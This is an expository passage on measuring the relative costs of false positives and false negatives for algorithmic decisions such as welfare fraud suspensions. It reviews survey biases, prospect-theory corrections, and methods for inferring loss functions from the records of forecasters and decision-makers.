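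### Rates and numbers of people

Thousands of ordinary people can make similar choices. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024), about 9,000 Americans chose from pairs of judges or algorithms that decide whether to release defendants before trial, or from pairs of bank managers or algorithms that approve loans. Each respondent saw ten pairs. Each option had three percentages: the rate of crime by people mistakenly released (or of loan defaults), and the false positive rates for white people and for minorities.

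Bansak and Paulson report that the crime rate had the strongest influence on respondents' choices. Each additional percentage point made respondents 1.1 points less likely to choose an option, compared with 0.6 points for the white false positive rate and 0.8 for the minority one. But a system that wrongly jails more people in general raises both false positive rates, and a one-point increase in both has a combined effect of 1.4 points, about 1.3 times that of the crime rate. In the loan scenario, the corresponding ratio is about 1.4. The crime rate's first place therefore depends partly on the survey having split one error into two columns, which Bansak and Paulson acknowledge makes the comparison difficult. They add that the label "crime rate" may have sounded more important than "false positive rate".

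Their figures are also about rates, but a loss function needs the cost of each individual error. The same survey answers can support opposite conclusions about which error is worse, depending on how common crime is. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 defendants would commit a crime if released, and treat the crime rate as the percentage of those 200 whom the judge releases, which is roughly how Bansak and Paulson interpret it. One percentage point of the crime rate is then 2 people, while one point of the false positive rate is 8 people. If wrongly jailing those 8 is 1.3 times as bad as wrongly releasing the 2, one wrongful release is about three times as bad as one wrongful detention. If half of all defendants would commit a crime, each point is 5 people, and the same answers make a wrongful detention 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful release.

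A welfare agency would face a worse version of this problem, because fraud is usually rare. If 30 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent, each percentage point of wrongful suspensions is nearly ten honest claimants, while each point of missed fraud is less than one case. Respondents who treat those points as equal imply that a missed fraud is about 32 times as bad as a wrongful suspension, and few of them would say so if asked. The participants in the cancer study were right to want both rates and counts, but a survey with room for only one should give the counts.

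People's choices also differed from what they said was important. Asked for their top priority in the release scenario, 26% of respondents named fairness between racial groups and 20% named a low false positive rate. But in their choices, respondents valued eliminating a 20-point gap between the groups' false positive rates only as much as reducing both rates by 3 points. Respondents had to work out the gap themselves, so some may have overlooked it. However, those with more education and those who spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight.

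### When the survey leaves out an error

A survey can't produce a cost ratio if respondents see only one side of the trade-off. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm, Medlar et al., 2025) reports a survey of 1,550 people in Finland about software that screens passenger records for criminals and terrorists. In each scenario, the software flagged some of 200 passengers, and police officers then found 1 to 30 false alarms and 0 to 4 real threats among those flagged. Respondents said whether they would prioritise catching criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if that meant fewer alerts.

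Each answer sets a limit on the number of false alarms that person would accept. Someone who saw 10 false alarms and prioritised security would presumably accept more than 10, and someone who prioritised privacy would want fewer. By combining the limits from everyone's answers, the researchers estimated that Finns would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers and 22 per 200 ferry passengers. They found these numbers surprisingly high. At the rate for air passengers, flights between the EU and other countries would require about 140,000 manual checks a day.

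The scenarios didn't mention criminals whom the software had missed, so the 26 can't be turned into a cost ratio. Wernick and colleagues left them out because nobody can count them in a system that is already in use, and they accept that people who knew of such cases might answer differently. The criminals who were caught don't provide a ratio either, because the number caught made no detectable difference to how many false alarms people accepted. If people accept 26 false alarms to catch one criminal, missing that criminal is at least 26 times as bad as a false alarm, but if they accept 26 to catch four, the figure is only 6.5. People who were weighing the errors should have accepted more false alarms when the software caught more criminals.

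Many respondents may have been stating a general view about security and privacy and paying little attention to the numbers, but the method would still have turned their answers into an estimate. The estimates are also close to the largest number of false alarms in any scenario (29.4 for women asked about air travel, against a maximum of 30), so they depend heavily on the researchers' assumption about how tolerance is distributed above that maximum. An agency could avoid both problems by asking respondents to choose between two options, each with its number of wrongful suspensions and missed frauds, and by including some options bad enough for almost everyone to reject.

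Wernick and colleagues suggest that the result may arise because Finns have high trust in the police, or because people think of false alarms as something that happens to others. The consequences of a false alarm probably matter too, since a flagged passenger in the scenario faced a police check of their personal information, which is much less serious than a conviction. In three experiments with 2,492 participants, Bystranowski and Hannikainen (2023) studied laws that punish conduct because it tends to accompany another crime. For example, a law might ban carrying large amounts of cash in order to catch drug dealers. People's attitudes to these laws depended mainly on how many innocent people would be convicted. If a welfare agency tells respondents that its system "flags claims for further checks" when it actually stops the payments, it should expect them to accept far too many false positives.

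## Biases in the answers, and how to detect and correct them

Respondents who understand a question can still give a distorted answer. Some distortions are harmless, because a system needs only the cost ratio. If people exaggerate the harm of a wrongful suspension and of a missed fraud by the same factor, the ratio stays the same. The biases that matter affect one error more than the other, or depend on how the agency worded the question.

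### Small probabilities

Answers to a standard gamble are usually small risks. Unfortunately, people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose under risk, represents this with a weighting function. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, use the form that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992:

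w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people take probabilities at face value. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed using such estimates to correct people's answers. Expected utility theory may be the right guide to what an agency should do, but it poorly describes how respondents answer. They would therefore interpret the answers with prospect theory, then make the decision with expected utility.

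Take the respondent from the earlier example who would accept at most a 5% risk of eviction to avoid a two-month suspension. That leaves a 95% chance of a good outcome, so under expected utility the suspension is 0.05 times as bad as eviction. With γ = 0.61, however,

w(0.95) = 0.969 / (0.969 + 0.161)^(1/0.61) ≈ 0.79.

The respondent treated a 95% chance as if it were 79%, so the suspension is about 0.21 times as bad as eviction, four times the uncorrected figure.

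This doesn't yet allow for loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose the respondent takes the suspension as the starting point, so that eviction would be a loss and keeping the payments a gain. The formula for the corrected value is then

w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses, and λ is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for λ, the harm of the suspension rises to 0.24.

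The effect on the cost ratio is quite different. The same respondent would accept only a 1% risk of eviction to prevent a missed fraud, and the agency should correct that answer too:

| Correction | Harm of a suspension | Harm of a missed fraud | Cost ratio | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| Loss aversion only | 0.11 | 0.022 | 4.8 | 0.83 |
| Weighting only | 0.21 | 0.088 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
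| Both | 0.24 | 0.089 | 2.7 | 0.73 |

Loss aversion roughly doubles both harms, so it nearly cancels out of their ratio. Probability weighting multiplies a stated 1% by almost nine but a stated 5% by only four, so uncorrected gambles exaggerate the ratio between a larger harm and a smaller one. But an agency that valued the missed fraud by some other method and corrected only the suspension would get a ratio of more than 20.

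People's tendency to distort probabilities is well established. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average sensitivity to probabilities of 0.68, where 1 would mean no distortion. The size of the bias in any particular survey is hard to predict, since study characteristics explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity.

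A survey can avoid small probabilities by using a milder outcome than eviction in the gamble. Respondents would then accept a higher risk, and at a stated risk of 35% the weighting formula multiplies the harm by only 1.4. Imai and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the insensitivity disappeared when people saw samples of the possible outcomes as well as the stated probabilities. An agency could let respondents draw a few dozen simulated outcomes before they answer.

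### Objections to the correction

The best argument for the correction is that it makes different methods agree. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured the loss aversion and probability weighting of 99 Dutch students individually, instead of assuming average values. The standard gamble initially gave significantly higher values than the time trade-off for three health states, but the differences were no longer significant after correction. For one moderate condition, the standard gamble value fell from 0.71 to 0.46 and the time trade-off value from 0.61 to 0.44.

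Agreement of this kind can be misleading. *The Corrective Approach* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) itself notes that the corrected values seem low and bunched together. A formula that pushes every value towards the middle of the scale will make two methods agree more closely, even if neither measures what people think more accurately.

Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023), in *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, showed 66 German students the corrected and uncorrected values of their own time trade-off answers for three conditions and asked which fitted their view better. Most chose the uncorrected value, though the majority was statistically significant only for the mildest condition. The students also rated each condition on a scale from death to full health. Their average ratings were 0.80, 0.63 and 0.38, compared with time trade-off values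 of 0.81, 0.73 and 0.46 before correction and 0.59, 0.48 and 0.25 after it. The ratings were below the uncorrected values, as the theory predicts, but by much less than the correction lowered them.

Another test checks whether a person's gambles are consistent with each other. Suppose someone values condition A at 0.9 and condition B at 0.8 in gambles between full health and death. They should then be indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble with equal chances of full health and B, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. People often demand more than a 50% chance of full health. In *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, Oliver (2003) ran a version of this test with 30 respondents, using years of life instead of illnesses, and tried five corrections. Only the correction with loss aversion and no probability weighting made the answers more consistent than expected utility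 did. This is a problem for an agency because loss aversion alone barely changes the cost ratio, while probability weighting changes it a lot.

In Bleichrodt and colleagues' 2005 experiment with 65 Spanish economics students, prospect theory fitted the answers better than its rivals. But it improved on expected utility only when one option was certain, and expected utility did just as well when both were risky. An agency could therefore ask respondents to compare two risky options, which might make a correction unnecessary. However, the students may have overweighted small probabilities less than people usually do.

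A correction for loss aversion also depends on whose parameters it uses. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates and found that, on average, people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. Most of the evidence comes from students, however, and *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) found that only 28% of students accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bad bet on average, compared with 60% of a representative sample of Americans. Across three representative surveys, about half of the respondents were loss tolerant, meaning that they gave losses less weight than gains. Loss tolerance was especially common among people with low incomes and little education, so a correction based on students could be particularly wrong for welfare claimants.

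For someone with a λ of 0.8, the full formula gives a harm of 0.10 for the suspension, less than half the figure for the average λ. But if the agency corrects both errors in the same way, the cost ratio changes only from 2.7 to 3.0.

Finally, loss aversion may not be a mistake. Lipman and colleagues suggest that society might reasonably value preventing a loss of health more than an equal improvement. A family that has planned around its benefit may likewise suffer more from losing £400 than it would gain from an extra £400. Correcting for loss aversion would then leave out part of the harm the agency wants to measure.

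Given these objections, it makes more sense to use the correction to test how much the answer could change than to apply it routinely. In the example, it shows that the threshold could be 0.70 or 0.83.

### Questions about money

People ask for more in compensation for a loss than they would pay to prevent it, partly because of loss aversion and limited budgets. In *A New Meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA Disparity*, Tunçel and Hammitt (2014) pooled 338 estimates and found that willingness to accept was on average about 3.3 times willingness to pay. If an agency asked claimants what compensation they would want for a suspension, but asked taxpayers what they would pay to prevent a missed fraud, it could raise the ratio of the two error costs from three to almost ten. That would raise the threshold for suspension from 0.75 to 0.91.

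Plott and Zeiler (2005) gave people training, paid practice and anonymity, and the gap between what they would pay for a mug and what they would accept to sell it disappeared. An agency can't easily let people practise having their benefits stopped, but it can ask the same kind of question about both errors so that most of the gap cancels out.

The gap would not cancel if loss aversion applied only to large losses, because a suspension is a large loss for one household, while each taxpayer's share of a missed fraud is tiny. Several researchers have claimed that loss aversion disappears for small stakes. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023) argue in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size* that these researchers used a definition that can confuse loss aversion with other effects, such as probability weighting.

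People also promise more in surveys than they pay in practice, which economists call hypothetical bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, compared hypothetical and actual payments in 28 studies. The median hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the actual one, while a few extreme results raised the mean to 2.6. If respondents exaggerate equally about both errors, the ratio is safe. But paying to protect honest families sounds more generous than paying to catch cheats, so the bias probably raises the relative cost of a wrongful suspension. Researchers try to reduce it by warning people about it beforehand, asking how certain they are of each answer, and telling them truthfully that the results will affect policy. (That last step gives respondents a reason to exaggerate on purpose, which is a problem for whoever combines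 the answers.)

### Numbers and wording

People often give little weight to the number of victims in a question. In a study by Desvousges and colleagues (1993), separate groups said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

This insensitivity to scope lets the survey designer determine the cost ratio by accident. Suppose respondents would pay £20 to prevent 100 wrongful suspensions and £20 to prevent 1,000 missed frauds, mainly because £20 feels like a decent contribution to a good cause. The implied cost ratio is ten to one. If the survey had described 1,000 cases of each error, they would still have offered £20 for each, and the ratio would have been one to one. The Finns who accepted about as many false alarms however many criminals the software caught may have answered similarly.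 It helps to show different quantities side by side, so that respondents can see what is changing, and to use numbers small enough to imagine.

Anchoring pulls answers towards whatever number people have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) had American students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for various goods. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only weak effects in similar experiments, so the keyboard result is probably not typical. Still, respondents will probably give higher ratios if the first question is whether 100 missed frauds are as bad as one wrongful suspension than if it is whether two are. The agency should start different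 respondents at different numbers, then check whether the starting number predicts the final answer.

Framing effects occur when two descriptions of the same facts produce different choices. *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (Kühberger, 1998), a meta-analysis of 136 studies, found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. For the fraud system, "50 honest claimants lose their payments" will probably seem worse than "950 honest claimants in 1,000 are unaffected". An agency that described suspensions in the first way and fraud in the second would raise the ratio.

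The wording of a standard gamble has a similar effect. *Testing the internal consistency of the standard gamble in 'success' and 'failure'* (2004) found that people gave conditions significantly higher values when the researcher described the treatment by its chance of failure instead of its chance of success. A higher value means a smaller harm, so asking about the risk of eviction would probably make a suspension seem less bad than asking about the chance of keeping one's home. Neither wording made people's answers more consistent. The usual remedy is to describe both errors in the same terms and give half the respondents the opposite wording, so that the agency can measure how much the wording changes the answers.

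### Acts, omissions and refusals

People tend to judge harm from an act more severely than the same harm from a failure to act. This omission bias could affect answers about claims, because suspending a claim is an act, while a claim is paid if nobody intervenes. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 21 samples and estimated the average difference at 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error. The difference was larger for judgements of blame than for actual decisions.

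This bias raises the cost of a wrongful suspension relative to a missed fraud. It could lower that relative cost in a system that withholds every payment until a check clears the claim, because there the agency misses a fraud by actively deciding to pay. An agency can test for the bias by describing the same errors to respondents under both procedures. If the ratio of the two costs changes a lot although the consequences are the same, respondents are judging the agency's conduct as well as the harm. Many people would defend that judgment because they think a state has a stronger duty not to take money from the innocent than to stop others from taking it. Whether to remove the effect is therefore a political decision, and the agency should at least report its size.

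Some respondents refuse to trade one error for the other at all. Psychologists use the term "protected value" for a value that someone won't trade for anything. As with protest answers, the agency distorts the ratio whether it drops these respondents or takes their answers literally.

Some refusals are less absolute than they sound. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that many people dropped their refusal after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm to the protected value was small and unlikely. So the survey could ask someone who refuses whether they would accept one day-long suspension, followed by an apology, to stop a million-pound fraud. Those who say yes have a finite ratio, which the agency can look for with further questions. The agency should report how many people still say no instead of inventing a ratio for them.

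### Imagining the harm

Most respondents have never had a benefit wrongly stopped, and people are poor at predicting how a misfortune would feel, often underestimating how well they would adapt. In a study by Sackett and Torrance (1978), the public valued life on kidney dialysis at 0.39 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. The public therefore put the loss from full health at 0.61, about 40% more than the patients' 0.44. Such differences aren't universal, and a meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues (2006) found no significant overall difference between the values of patients and the public.

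This bias would inflate the cost of errors with lasting consequences, such as wrongly refusing a disability benefit for years. It is less likely to matter for a two-month suspension, which ends before anyone has had time to adapt. People may also not fully adapt to losing an income. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and found that people who lost their jobs remained less satisfied with life on average, even after finding new ones. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) found that people rated life with a disability more favourably after being asked to think about how they had adapted to past difficulties. For a suspension, it would be simpler to give extra attention to people who have been through one.

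The examples in a survey can also mislead people about how often a system is wrong. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed people 30 sentences from descriptions of laptops or jackets, along with a classifier's guess about which product each sentence described. Three of the classifiers made eight mistakes each, so they were 73% accurate. People thought a classifier was 66% accurate when its mistakes were on easy sentences, such as one about pockets and a hood, and 78% accurate when its mistakes were on sentences that could have described either product. Participants said they tended to side with the classifier when in doubt.

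That experiment measured how accurate a classifier seemed, not how serious its mistakes were, and the mistakes, such as labelling a jacket as a laptop, harmed nobody. But a similar effect could bias judgements of seriousness. A survey might illustrate wrongful suspensions with a claimant whose payslips clearly prove her innocence, or with one whose records look suspicious. Both claimants lose the same amount of money, but the system looks careless in the first case and its error looks forgivable in the second. If the agency wants a cost for the average wrongful suspension, it should pick its examples at random from real errors and state the number of errors separately.

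### Contradictory answers

Legal researchers have long known that two reasonable methods can give different thresholds for the same person. They asked mock jurors how sure of a defendant's guilt they would have to be to convict, and also had them rate the four possible outcomes of a trial. The ratings imply a threshold, by the same formula that applies to welfare claims. *In Search of Reasonable Doubt* (Dane, 1985) compared several such methods and found that they disagreed. Ratings of outcomes typically imply a much lower threshold than the one jurors state.

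Suppose a juror rates both correct verdicts at 100, a wrongful conviction at 0 and a wrongful acquittal at 30. These ratings imply a threshold for conviction of 100 / (100 + 70) = 0.59, but the same juror might well say that they would need to be 90% certain of guilt. A 90% threshold would require rating a wrongful acquittal at about 89, almost as good as a correct verdict. Connolly (1987) argued in *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals* that very high standards of proof require surprising judgements of this kind about freeing the guilty.

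It is unclear which answer reflects people's real views. Jurors have heard all their lives that conviction requires near certainty, so they may partly be repeating that when they answer 90%. But few people who rate an outcome at 30 mean that it is exactly 70% as far from perfect as the worst outcome. For a welfare agency, ratings are the weaker evidence, because respondents can give them without considering a decision. Asking whether to suspend a claim that is 80% likely to be fraudulent is closer to the decision the system has to make.

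People can answer the same question differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six pairs of patients, changing the order to make the repetition harder to notice. In the larger study, which analysed 52 people, answers about the easy pairs hardly ever changed. For the three pairs that divided opinion, people departed from their own most common answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 answered consistently on all six pairs.

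People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so they don't seem to have been careless. They changed their minds most when they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Mistakes in such close calls do little harm, but surveyors need the answers to close calls to work out a cost ratio.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and had the models decide every pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Part of the disagreement is due to having only 60 answers per session, since even models of an artificial respondent who never changed agreed on only 89%. Still, a system that learned a person's values from one session would differ from one that learned them from another session almost as much as from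 a system based on someone else.

### Is there a ratio to find?

People may therefore have no cost ratio until somebody asks for one. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1991) described two extremes in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* At one, people have a ready answer to any clear question, and the researcher only has to avoid distorting it. At the other, they have a few basic values and must work out everything else on the spot, so the question inevitably helps shape the answer. Fischhoff thought people are more likely to have ready answers about familiar matters whose consequences they have experienced.

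Paul Slovic (1995) argued in *The Construction of Preference* that people often build their preferences while answering. His best evidence was the preference reversal, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein had demonstrated in 1971. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. If people were reporting values they already held, choosing and pricing would rank the bets in the same order. Imai and colleagues found that the measurement method was the most important predictor of the risk attitudes that researchers found, which supports Slovic. They doubt that these attitudes are stable preferences.

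Others think careful methods can solve the problem. The economist Charles Plott (1996) proposed that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback, so early inconsistencies fade. An expert panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government in 1993 that well-designed willingness-to-pay surveys could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point when courts assess environmental damage. Some evidence also suggests that surveys can measure something real, since the gain-loss attitudes that Chapman and colleagues measured were about as stable over six months as other economic preferences and were related to how much people gambled and invested in stocks.

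Plott's argument is weaker for error costs than for shopping, because hardly anyone gets repeated feedback on suspending strangers' benefits. Deliberation is the most plausible substitute for that feedback. Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999) had 60 people in Yorkshire discuss priorities in health care at two meetings. At first, about half wanted to give smokers, heavy drinkers and illegal drug users lower priority, but after discussion many no longer did. We can't tell from the experiment whether discussion uncovered values people already held or, as Slovic could argue, created new ones.

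An agency has to decide what to claim for its ratio, even if it leaves the dispute unsettled. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) recommended that researchers act as architects, who help people build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover an existing one. On that view, the agency should publish the wording, the arguments respondents heard and the results under alternative wordings, because the wording and arguments helped to produce the ratio. The participants in the cancer trial knew which error was worse but not by how much. This suggests a middle position, that people may well have settled views about the direction of the asymmetry but only a vague range for its size. If so, reporting one ratio to two decimal places would be a mistake even if the survey were free of bias.

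### Checks before using a ratio

The agency should first repeat some questions with the same people about two weeks later, in a different order. Changes on close calls are normal. Frequent changes on lopsided choices mean that people weren't paying attention or didn't understand. If individuals' answers change but the average doesn't, the agency can use the average and should ignore any one person's ratio. If the average also changes without any relevant news, the survey has measured something temporary and can't provide a stable threshold.

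The survey should also include a choice in which one option is better in every respect, such as 20 wrongful suspensions and 100 missed frauds against 30 and 150. Anybody who picks the second option has misread the table or stopped reading. Discarding these people's answers could skew the sample, because some groups have more trouble with numbers than others. Chapman and colleagues mention two Dutch studies that tried to measure loss aversion in representative samples but got estimates for fewer than 30% of participants, because so many chose options that were worse in every respect. If many people do this, the agency should rewrite the survey, but if only a few do, it can calculate the ratio with and without them. Richelshagen and colleagues made this comparison for 13 of their 66 students and found little effect on the results.

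To check for insensitivity to scope, the agency can ask two groups the person trade-off question, one about 100 wrongful suspensions and the other about 10. Using separate groups is a stricter test than asking the same people twice, because people who remember their first answer can divide it by ten. If both groups name the same number of missed frauds, respondents are expressing a general attitude or repeating a number that sounds large, and the agency shouldn't calculate a ratio from either answer. If the second group's number is smaller but well above a tenth of the first group's, people may think that harm doesn't grow in proportion to the number of cases. A single ratio then applies only to numbers of cases close to those in the question.

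The last check is to measure the ratio by a second method, preferably one with different weaknesses. Respondents who have chosen between systems with different numbers of errors could also decide whether to suspend individual claims with stated probabilities of fraud. If the two ratios differ in size but imply that the same error is worse, the agency has a range of thresholds and can leave the claims that fall within it to caseworkers. If one ratio implies that a wrongful suspension is worse and the other that a missed fraud is worse, the agency has no basis for choosing a threshold from the survey. Agreement is encouraging only if the two methods don't share a bias. Both of these methods describe suspension as something the agency does and payment as something it allows, so omission bias could raise both ratios by the same amount and go unnoticed.

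## Inferring error costs from observed decisions

Two surveys can agree and still be wrong in the same way, because both depend on what people say they value. Economists call these answers stated preferences, and they call the values implied by people's actual choices revealed preferences. If someone has made many decisions under uncertainty, a researcher can work out which error costs would make those decisions sensible, then use those costs to check or replace a survey.

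### Persistent errors

Suppose a finance ministry's forecasts of the budget deficit turn out too high in 15 years out of 20. Under squared-error loss this looks irrational, because the ministry could do better by lowering every forecast a little. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, turn the problem around. They suppose that the forecaster is rational and look for the loss function that would make these forecasts the best ones. The search covers the family

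L(e) = [α + (1 − 2α) × 1(e < 0)] × |e|^k,

where e is the actual value minus the forecast, and 1(e < 0) equals 1 if the forecast was too high and 0 otherwise. An under-prediction therefore has a weight of α and an over-prediction a weight of 1 − α. The researcher chooses k, which is 1 for lin-lin loss and 2 for quad-quad, and estimates α from the errors.

Under lin-lin loss, the best forecast is the quantile that the actual value falls below with probability α, so α is the share of forecasts that are too high. For the ministry, that share is 0.75. The implied cost ratio is 0.75 / 0.25, so the ministry treats under-predicting the deficit as three times as costly as over-predicting it.

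Under quad-quad loss, the sizes of the errors also matter, and α is the over-predictions' share of the total error. If the 15 over-predictions averaged one percentage point and the five under-predictions averaged two, α is 15 / (15 + 10) = 0.6 and the ratio is 1.5. The researcher's choice of k therefore halves the ratio inferred from the same record.

The researcher can use this method without knowing how the ministry made its forecasts, but it works only if nothing the ministry knew at the time would have predicted its mistakes, once the asymmetry is allowed for. Under lin-lin loss, the forecasts should be too high 75% of the time whatever last year's deficit was. If they were too high 95% of the time after large deficits and 55% of the time after small ones, the average could still be 75%, but no single α would fit, and the ministry would be failing to use information it had.

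Elliott and colleagues applied this to deficit forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD for the G7 countries. They found strong asymmetries, and for some countries under-predicting the deficit appeared up to three times as costly as over-predicting it. France was close to symmetric, with an α of 0.54 for the IMF's forecasts. In *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019) repeated the estimate for France with data they collected for 1980 to 2000 and got 0.45, with a standard error of 0.11. The approximate 95% interval runs from over-prediction being about three times as costly to under-prediction being twice as costly, so two decades of annual forecasts were not enough to establish which error the IMF thought worse.

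### The Federal Reserve

Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, studied the US central bank's quarterly inflation forecasts from late 1968 to mid-1998. They tended to be too low until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979 and too high afterwards. The working-paper version, Capistrán Carmona (2005), puts the later bias at about half a percentage point. Using quad-quad loss, which weights squared errors differently for over- and under-prediction, it estimates that under-predicting inflation was a third as costly as over-predicting it before Volcker and four times as costly from his chairmanship onwards.

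Caution explains the later period. A central bank that sets interest rates to bring its inflation forecast to a target, and fears overshooting more than undershooting, will aim slightly low. Its forecast equals the target, but inflation averages less than both.

An earlier study by Christina and David Romer had found the forecasts unbiased. Their data ran from 1965 to 1991, and the errors before and after Volcker's appointment nearly cancelled out. A welfare agency could make the same mistake by pooling its caseworkers' predictions. If half of the caseworkers predict incomes that are too high 75% of the time and the other half do so 25% of the time, the combined record looks symmetric even though none of them has symmetric costs.

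### Costs or mistakes

All such estimates may be misleading if the forecaster is simply bad at forecasting. Inflation rose for much of the 1970s and then fell, so staff who were slow to notice each change would have made errors in the same directions as the ones on record. Capistrán Carmona argues that such slow learning does not easily explain how long the biases lasted or why they changed sign. That argument is reasonable for the nineteen years after 1979, but it is harder to believe that the Federal Reserve of the 1970s considered unexpectedly high inflation less harmful than unexpectedly low inflation, and wasn't just repeatedly surprised by it.

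Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that even a small departure from symmetric loss makes the standard tests of rationality unreliable, so they have little ability to tell an irrational forecaster from one whose errors have unequal costs. Patton and Timmermann derive tests that work when the loss function is unknown, but these require assumptions about how the data arise.

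Testing whether known information predicts the errors will catch a forecaster who neglects that information, but not one who is always too pessimistic by the same amount. Comparing easy forecasts with hard ones can help detect the second kind, because the deliberate bias of a forecaster with unequal error costs grows with uncertainty. In the earlier example, the right adjustment under lin-lin loss was £42 for a steady income and £168 for an irregular one. A caseworker whose forecasts are £100 too low for both kinds of claimant is probably doing so out of bad habit, not because of unequal error costs.

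### What a perfect record could reveal

Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters’ Preferences*, asked whether a researcher who knows the full probability distribution behind every forecast can recover the loss function of a forecaster who makes no mistakes. The answer depends partly on how varied the forecaster's situations are. If every distribution is symmetric, the mean and the median are the same, so the researcher can't tell squared-error loss from absolute loss by looking at the forecasts.

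Some loss functions also lead to identical forecasts in every possible situation. Lieli and Stinchcombe prove that these are extremely rare among continuous loss functions, and that all the others can be recovered, up to a change of unit, from a record with a huge amount of variation, including in which outcomes are possible. Unfortunately, lin-lin loss is one of the few that can't be recovered.

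Lieli and colleagues give a family of losses in which two forecasters can disagree about which error is worse and still both always report the median. Suppose the actual value is 1. Under one loss in the family, forecasting 2 is three times as bad as forecasting 0, while under another, forecasting 0 is about 2.4 times as bad as forecasting 2. A researcher can't detect this disagreement from the forecasts, so an α of 0.5 doesn't show that errors of equal size are equally bad, unless the researcher has some other reason to think that only the size and direction of the error matter.

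This would be acceptable for an agency that wanted to copy an experienced caseworker's income predictions, because it would need only the quantile. The agency would be making a mistake if it treated α as a measure of how much worse a £400 shortfall is than a £400 overpayment.

Limiting a forecaster's options can reveal more about their loss function. Many loss functions besides squared error make the mean the best forecast, and Lieli and colleagues show that one can tell them apart if forecasters must choose an outcome that could actually happen. For example, if a claimant has a 60% chance of earning £1,000 and a 40% chance of earning nothing, two caseworkers with different losses of this kind would both predict the mean, £600. If they must choose between £1,000 and £0, the one with squared-error loss picks £1,000, the likelier outcome. The other considers predicting £1,000 for someone who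 earns nothing twice as bad as the reverse, and so picks £0, because the expected loss from predicting £1,000 (0.4 × 2) is higher than from predicting £0 (0.6 × 1).

### Yes/no decisions

Decisions to suspend or pay a claim are limited in the same way. Inverse decision theory recovers the costs behind such decisions by starting from a rule that people already follow and finding the costs that would justify it, whereas ordinary decision theory starts from the costs and finds the best rule. Laidlaw and Russell trace the inverse approach to work by Davies and by Swartz and colleagues (2006). Swartz and colleagues applied it to cervical cancer screening, where doctors decide on treatment from the results of a few tests.

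When a doctor relies on a few yes/no tests, their decisions only narrow the error costs to a range. Suppose there are two tests, and the probability of disease is 60% if both are positive, 20% if only the first is, 8% if only the second is and 1% if neither is. A doctor who treats the first two groups and not the others has a treatment threshold between 8% and 20%. This implies that the doctor considers missing the disease between 4 and 11.5 times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Watching the same doctor for another thousand patients wouldn't narrow the range, since no patient has a probability between 8% and 20%.

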